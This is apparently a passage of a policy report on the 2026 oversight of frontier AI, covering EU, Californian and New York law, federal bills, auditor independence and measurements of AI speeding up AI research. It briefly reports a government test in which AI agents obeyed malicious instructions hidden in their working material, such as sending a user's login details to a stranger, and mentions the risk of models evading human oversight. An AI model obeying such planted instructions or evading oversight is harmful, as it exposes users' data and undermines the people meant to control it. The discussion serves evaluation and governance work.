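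The US centre for AI safety is very small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

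The centre's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, shows what it could do before then. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, such as an order to send a user's login details to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than the American ones. The centre could run these tests without DeepSeek's consent because anyone can download the models. It would have needed consent to test a model that exists only on a company's own computers.

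The White House has meanwhile set up a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it told AI companies in October to report incidents. It also set the December deadline for hiring outside auditors under the White House Accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration's approach already amounts to approving advanced models before release. The American government has a lot of influence over these companies, but little of it rests on a statute about AI. Neither the companies nor the public can therefore be sure what happens if a company refuses to comply, or whether the next president will want the same things.

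### What the law requires in December 2026

Most laws on advanced AI determine which models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York use 10²⁶, ten times as many. People disagree about whether such thresholds still cover the right models.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

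The requirement to hire an outside evaluator is in the Code of Practice, not in the Act itself. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, and they choose the outsiders themselves. After release they must also give some external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards.

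The rule on outside evaluation has two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if the developer searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable because evaluators are scarce, but it also lets a developer that is content with the shortage avoid evaluation.

The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, when documents are not enough to determine whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. This power is the closest now in force to a bank examiner's, though the AI Office has no teams stationed at developers.

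The main gap is internal deployment. The Act applies to models on the European market. It largely exempts research and development before release, and also exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes. The Code asks signatories to assess risks during development, but only for models they mean to release. Anthropic's Model 2 would probably fall outside both the Act and the Code, although a lawyer could argue that a model that helps build commercial products is not purely internal.

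**California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model above the law's computing threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The threshold counts operations used in later fine-tuning, so a model can cross it after its first release. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

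SB 53 covers internal use much more directly than the European law. A developer must address in its framework the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also send state officials summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The summaries are not made public.

But no outsider has to check any of it. A developer must only describe how it uses outside evaluators, if it uses any, and it chooses them itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state will probably catch only egregious violations. It also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The second objection is more serious because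 outside verification would not supply the missing standard.

Still, openness has some value. According to the bill author's summary on the California Senate website, European developers send their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California makes companies publish theirs, with redactions. Californians can therefore read more than Europeans can, although European officials can investigate more. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI policy elsewhere in America and abroad.

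**New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safety protocols, but later amendments brought it close to SB 53. The act uses the same training and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and treats internal use in much the same way, but developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. It does not require an outside evaluator, and as under SB 53, developers choose any evaluator they use. It creates an office to oversee developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office could in time apply some of the practices of bank supervision to AI, if it hires people who understand the technology.

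Newer state laws on verification have so far been cautious. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a new Virginia law directs officials to study whether independent verification organisations would work, but imposes no requirements. California's SB 813 would certify such organisations. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan have introduced bills that go further by requiring outside audits.

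CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around making developers write and publish safety frameworks. That consensus is modest, since these laws do much more to make developers describe their own testing than to make anyone else repeat it.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the federal government a much larger role. None of them is law, and none has passed either chamber.

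The FRONTIER Act has the longest history, having grown out of a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* explains that the draft covered roughly the same large developers as SB 53 and required an audit every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI model development. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a version without the rest of the package. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that its duties varied with the size of the developer. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

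Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues compare them as follows.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
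|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval | No general approval, but the government could block a dangerous model | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Power over the pace of development | No direct power | No direct power | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

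Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would place public employees inside companies, the way bank supervisors work inside banks. They would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Approval only at release would miss a model like Model 2. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises an earlier Senate bill on the same grounds, because the bill would have created a federal testing programme without requiring companies to disclose models before training them or using them internally.

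The regulator could also require companies to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would probably be the easiest to enforce, since inspectors can measure computing power. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much harder, because evaluators would first have to agree on how to measure that growth.

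The draft's greatest weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work grew so fast in 2026 that evaluators who arrived 18 months later could be inspecting a very different company. Until evaluators were in place, the Secretary would have to decide whether to halt a model based mostly on what the company disclosed.

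There is also a case for private verification. Freedman and Hadfield backed the original FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for verifiers, moving expertise out of the AI companies and into a separate profession. Freedman is not neutral, since he runs Fathom, which promotes such verifiers. Schiff wrote in September that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard, and that a law should require them. Private verifiers could do that job if the law gave them the same access as officials.

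The prospects of all three are uncertain. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

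### Too few experts

The most common objection to government testing is that governments can't hire the people they need. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and AI companies pay far more. Federal hiring is also slow, and a security clearance can add months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for federal testing before release would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with every new model. An understaffed agency would have to either delay models needlessly or approve them without testing them properly.

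American spending makes this worry plausible. In six months of fundraising, METR secured commitments worth around seven times CAISI's annual budget.

But the shortage looks less severe given how few companies need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of leading developers at roughly five, and suggests that a government could test their models faster and more independently than a private profession built from scratch. If each company had a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the government would need about 30 evaluators, plus support staff and specialists. Britain already employs more than 90 technical people. It recruited some of its senior researchers from leading AI companies, so money and flexible hiring rules can evidently solve much of the problem.

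A government can also hire outside experts for particular jobs, as the EU AI Act allows. They would do the technical work while officials kept the power to demand access. This would not increase the number of experts, though, and an evaluator who joins a government is no longer available to METR or a private auditor.

### Political pressure and dual roles

A government evaluator depends on politicians, even if it does not depend on companies. ABC News reports that officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, adds that three senior officials were to move there and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some critics fear the White House will alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry.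 Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Nobody has produced an example of the White House changing a finding, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so an outsider could not notice a change. Members of Congress were asking about the lack of published findings before the reported move, so the move cannot fully explain it.

Pressure could also work against a company. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. An administration with the power to approve models could delay a release over a similar dispute and call it a safety decision. The MONITOR Act's licensing power would be the easiest to abuse this way, because a licensing official can harm a company simply by failing to act.

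Legislators can reduce these dangers but not remove them. They could require the evaluator to publish its reasons, let companies appeal to a court, and fund the evaluator through a fixed levy on developers so that it does not need to ask for money every year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already gets its money from fees that banks must pay whether or not they like its findings. Private auditors are less exposed to political pressure, but they have an incentive to please their clients.

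The last objection is that the same government departments both promote AI and test it. CAISI has "innovation" in its name and belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job is to help American business. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may well be right, but a body that helps advertise one country's products will find it awkward to report that they are unsafe. Britain has a milder version of the problem, since the department that houses its institute also tries to attract investment from AI companies.

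The practical reason for this arrangement is that, while testing is voluntary, companies are more likely to share their models with a department they regard as friendly. That reason would largely disappear if the law compelled access. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until Congress split it in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. None of the three bills would separate the two roles for AI, because all of them put the new regulator in the Department of Commerce.

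## How selection and payment affect what auditors report

Each company that signed the White House Accord will choose its own external auditor and pay for the audit unless someone else offers to. This arrangement, known as auditee pays, is normal elsewhere. Companies hire the accountants who check their books, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

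### How an honest auditor becomes lenient

Suppose an AI company pays an auditor $1 million a year, and a critical report would lower the chance of renewal from 90 to 70 per cent. The report would then cost the auditor $200,000 of next year's expected income. If a lenient report had a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $2 million, the expected cost of leniency would be only $100,000, making it the better business decision. These figures are invented, but most auditing reforms try either to reduce the income an auditor can expect to lose by being critical or to raise the expected cost of being lenient.

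Few auditors would do this calculation, but a report can favor the company without anyone lying. An auditor decides which questions to ask, and asking whether an AI system could replace a researcher will probably get a more reassuring answer than asking how much it speeds researchers up. When the evidence is ambiguous, the auditor can accept the company's explanation or press for more. Someone also has to decide whether to include a criticism that is only partly proved. Each choice may be defensible, and readers never see the report a less friendly auditor would have written. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

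A company that can compare auditors before hiring one tends to end up with an auditor whose favourable opinion is sincere, so checking that auditor for dishonesty would find nothing.

A company can withhold future invitations to test its systems as well as payment, and an unpaid evaluator may care more about being invited back than a paid one does about its fee.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit each year to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the air and waste water. The court tried to keep these firms honest. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory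 more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

The safeguards did not work. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and factories in the study paid about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

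Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, picked at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
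- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but back-checks found that only 56 per cent were. The dust and soot readings were particularly suspicious because auditors put 73 per cent of them in a narrow band just under the limit, where a factory looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19 per cent of the back-checks for dust and soot fell in that band, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

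The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported more readings just under the limit than the back-checks found. By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to it than at those that had hired it. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

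The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's penalties, because it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

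The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor would skimp on it.

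The study lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes under study and had people on the study team, and the researchers later took the findings to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

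### What carries over to AI

The same audit firms in Gujarat reported different results depending on who had chosen and paid them, which is the finding that matters most for AI. Many proposals for AI rely on certifying auditors, but certification had not made the auditors in Gujarat accurate.

But pollution is far easier to check than AI. A back-checker can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled was so uncertain that a second evaluator's estimate of a factor of 1.4 would not have shown that METR was careless, let alone biased. Paying evaluators to agree with a back-checker might even do harm, since each would have a reason to guess the other's answer. Back-checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether a second team can reproduce a test score.

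Bias is harder to detect in judgements than in measurements, but there is evidence of it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies that issue debt and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. AI risk assessments also depend on judgement, which makes them more like credit ratings than measurements of chimney emissions.

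The market for AI audits is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess any of the about five leading AI companies in depth. An auditor needs months to learn how one of these companies works, so an assignment would have to last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same length for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books. They also think that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to be careful because they have more reputation to lose, but that American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

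### Enron and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms, with as much reputation to lose as any auditor, when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. A month earlier, Enron had admitted to overstating its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as too risky, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Weeks later, Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

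Enron also deceived its auditors, so the fees don't explain everything, but Congress treated them as an important cause. Besides creating the auditors' oversight board, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required a new lead partner on each audit every five years, and made a firm wait a year before auditing a company whose finance chief had just come from the audit team. Independent directors, rather than managers, now hire the auditor. The company still pays, and it can keep the same firm for decades. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission unsuccessfully asked Congress to make companies change firms.

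The results are mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better.

Boeing is an example of selection within a single company. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some of an aircraft maker's own employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing employed them and set their salaries. In 2018 and 2019, two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee found that several of the employees acting for the regulator had known about a 2012 simulator test of this software but had not told the regulator. In that test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the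 software and called the results catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The regulator's own staff also made mistakes, and Boeing withheld information from them. A 2020 law banned interference with the Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf, and gave the regulator a say in their appointment. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through pay and the order of layoffs. AI evaluators whose careers depend on the company they evaluate could face similar pressure, whatever their contracts call them.

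### Anthropic pays Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

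*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic will pay directly because neither source exists yet. Somebody has to pay in the meantime, but Anthropic could reduce its conflict of interest without waiting for a government. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront, so that a borrower could not hold back the fee if it disliked the result. Anthropic could similarly put five years of Accenture's fees into an account that it doesn't control.

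The fees may be the smaller part of Accenture's conflict of interest. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year and won't fail if it loses one evaluation contract. But it also earns money by helping other businesses use Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, they would damage a product their colleagues sell. American rules forbid accounting firms from having this kind of partnership with companies they audit.

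In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole may meet that standard, but the people who run its Claude business probably would not. Investors evidently liked Accenture's evaluation deal with Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading.

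Accenture does have a reason to do the work well, because it is putting in its own money and presumably hopes to sell evaluation to other AI companies. Arthur Andersen also had other clients to win and keep when it audited Enron, and it still approved misstated accounts.

### METR takes no cash

METR has done much more to keep its finances separate. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. METR lists donors including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says independent funding has let it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

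METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it has to run in order to test them. Gyges objects that this is payment in kind, since model use is the main thing these companies sell, and METR's share would sell for many millions of dollars on the open market. This objection overstates the problem, because if METR paid full price, it would be giving its donors' money to the companies it evaluates. The main problem with free access is that a company can withdraw it.

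Gyges also examines where the donors' money comes from. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. None of this shows that a donor asked METR for a softer finding.

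The shared background could just as easily lead METR to exaggerate the risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI is extremely dangerous.

Personal ties to the companies are harder to dismiss. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR writes that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

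METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report, but this has limits. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people who assessed the speed of Anthropic's research for METR was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's report still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment on the checklist from AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. That answer was correct, because the checklist asks only whether evaluators work for the company at the time. It also has no question about recent jobs, so METR's checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, did not mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

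Bak-Coleman found out about the evaluator's job talks from METR's own disclosures, and METR deserves credit for making them. But disclosing the talks does not make the evaluator want the job any less. METR could have taken the evaluator off the assessment.

METR also admitted that it dropped some weak but unflattering claims from its four-company pilot. This practice is harder to judge. Careful editors cut weak claims, and doing so is harmless if an evaluator is equally strict with weak claims that flatter the company. Otherwise it biases the report, and readers can't tell whether this happened because they don't see the omitted claims. METR was under pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, even though no fee was involved. However, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports include criticism that an auditor anxious to please would have softened, and few paid auditors have ever admitted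 to dropping unflattering claims.

Other evaluators have different rules about funding. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, accepts donations from AI companies' employees and may take payment for evaluations, though it has not yet done a paid one. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6 per cent. Transluce publishes these shares every year and does not give funders control over its work. This openness is admirable, but losing a third of its income would be painful for an organisation.

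Evaluators can also have ties to a developer's competitor, which could make them too harsh. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not bar the arrangement because of it.

### Comparing the remedies

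| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The threat to withhold this year's fee | The hope of a new contract |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Direct payment by the company | The company's choice of auditor, and its freedom to leave the pool |
| Compulsory levy | The threat to stop paying | The company's choice of auditor |
| Assignment by an outside body | The reward for a lenient reputation | Job offers, friendships and the need for cooperation |
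| Rotation | Long and comfortable relationships | The need to attract the next client |
| Cooling-off period | The prospect of a job at the company soon afterwards | Friendships and future invitations |
| Back-checks | The low risk of exposure | Honest disagreement about judgements |

Rotating auditors seems less effective than its popularity suggests. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at the same factory, and false reports were still common. An auditor who must find new clients has an incentive to appear lenient. Rotation would also cost more in AI, because each new team would spend months learning how the company works.

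A levy is a good way to raise the money, and levies already fund bank supervisors. It need not be large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their third level of audit costs several million dollars a year, so covering five leading developers might take about $25 million a year. But a levy alone leaves the company free to choose a friendly auditor and have the fund pay. METR has had independent funding for years and still worries about staying on good terms with the companies.

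The most important change is therefore to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. A lottery may not be practical, because excluding evaluators with conflicts of interest, such as Accenture for Anthropic or Goodfire for OpenAI, might leave only one or two candidates. A public body could instead appoint an evaluator for several years, give its reasons, and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a competitor owning shares in the evaluator. Insurers could also make the appointment if they had to pay for the harm. Under either arrangement, evaluators would no longer win business by pleasing the developer. They would also need a right of access, or the developer could still punish a critical evaluator by withholding it.

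A long cooling-off period for moves in either direction between AI companies and evaluators would keep many of the few qualified people out of evaluation altogether. A one-year wait before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, like the one bank examiners face, seems bearable. Requiring evaluators to step aside from assessing a company while they discuss a job there would be almost no burden, and METR could adopt that rule without waiting for a law.

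## Measuring from outside how much AI speeds up AI research

To measure AI's contribution, even an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor pays has to compare the developer's pace of research with the pace it would have had without AI. Nobody can observe that second pace, because the developer did use AI. Evaluators usually use an earlier period instead, when AI did less of the work. But since then the developer has also hired people, bought chips and had new ideas, and the comparison mixes the effects of these changes with the effect of AI.

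### Why the measures disagree

In 2026 Anthropic's engineers were each adding 8 times as much code as before, its staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. All three figures could be right, because work that AI has not sped up can limit the gains at each step between writing code and improving a model. Writing code is only part of running an experiment, many experiments produce nothing useful, and a better training method is only one of the things that improve a model.

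Amdahl's law gives a formula for this. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The expression after the slash is the time the work now takes, as a fraction of the time it used to take. Suppose, to invent a case, that AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.85 times as fast overall. Other values give these results:

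| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 2.1 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |

If AI speeds up only half the work, raising the speedup on that half from threefold to twelvefold adds little to overall speed. Extending the twelvefold speedup to four-fifths of the work roughly doubles overall speed. An evaluator therefore learns more by asking what researchers still have to wait for than by asking how fast the AI is.

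The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, which they don't. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each would have taken up to two days to code, and that they now test many more. The additional experiments are worth something, but probably less on average than the ones people were willing to spend two days on.

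### Asking people how much faster they are

The figure of 12 came from informal polls in October on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The answers have been rising. The median in Anthropic's March poll was 4, and a post by LessWrong user wunan quotes an earlier median of 2 among the company's heaviest AI users. The mean in that earlier survey was above 3, so a few high answers had pulled it well above the typical one. The October figure is also an average, so the typical answer may again have been lower.

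People also tend to answer the wrong question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026, and asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more the work is worth with AI). One value question was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answer was 3 for speed, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2.

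METR illustrates the difference between gains in speed and gains in value with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the gain in speed is large, but the dashboard may add little value to the project. A developer trying to measure how much AI accelerates its research needs to estimate the gain in value.

Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in an earlier METR trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to take part. METR recommends that AI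 companies ask about value and put the questions to managers, who have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

In the earlier trial, run in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The slowdown is out of date because it reflects the models of early 2025. The error of about 40 percentage points is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, though people who have used AI every day for a year may judge its effect on their speed more accurately.

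METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that newer models probably sped developers up, but that its trials could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they did not want to do that work without AI. Those were the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trials understated the gain. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer showed how much they were getting done. Trials of this kind become harder to run as AI tools improve, because fewer developers are willing to work without them.

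### What eight times as much code implies

Records of finished work avoid these problems because nobody has to remember anything or stop using AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, asked what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would imply for research as a whole.

Kwa's simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to describe output that needs more than one input:

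research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The two exponents of 0.5 represent the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa shows that the increase in research output barely depends on how well extra code can stand in for extra thinking, because people move their time to wherever it is most useful. If extra code were of little use without extra thinking, researchers would spend most of their time thinking. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if coding had become more than 20 times faster, which would have freed a great deal of time for thought. If code could easily replace thinking, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same eightfold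 rise. Research output increases by a little under threefold in both cases.

The eightfold rise in code is also hard to reconcile with thinking being a strict bottleneck. If research needed a fixed amount of thinking for each line of code, instant coding would at most double the amount of research, and so the amount of useful code. Either researchers can get some benefit from more code without more thinking, or much of the new code isn't contributing to research.

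Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suspects the latter. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, the estimated ratio for developers allowed to use AI was between 1.2 and 2.6. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Rush suggests that the code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it could have very little value. Together these would reduce an eightfold increase in code by a factor of 3, leaving about 2.7 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then give a gain in research output of only a factor of 1.6.

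Kwa's own central estimate is about a 2.5-fold gain for researchers, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If computing power is unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers becomes a 1.8-fold gain in research progress, and a 1.6-fold gain becomes a 1.3-fold gain. The same count of code is therefore consistent with either a modest acceleration or one close to Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic could narrow this range by having somebody examine a sample of the code, which an outsider cannot do.

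### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

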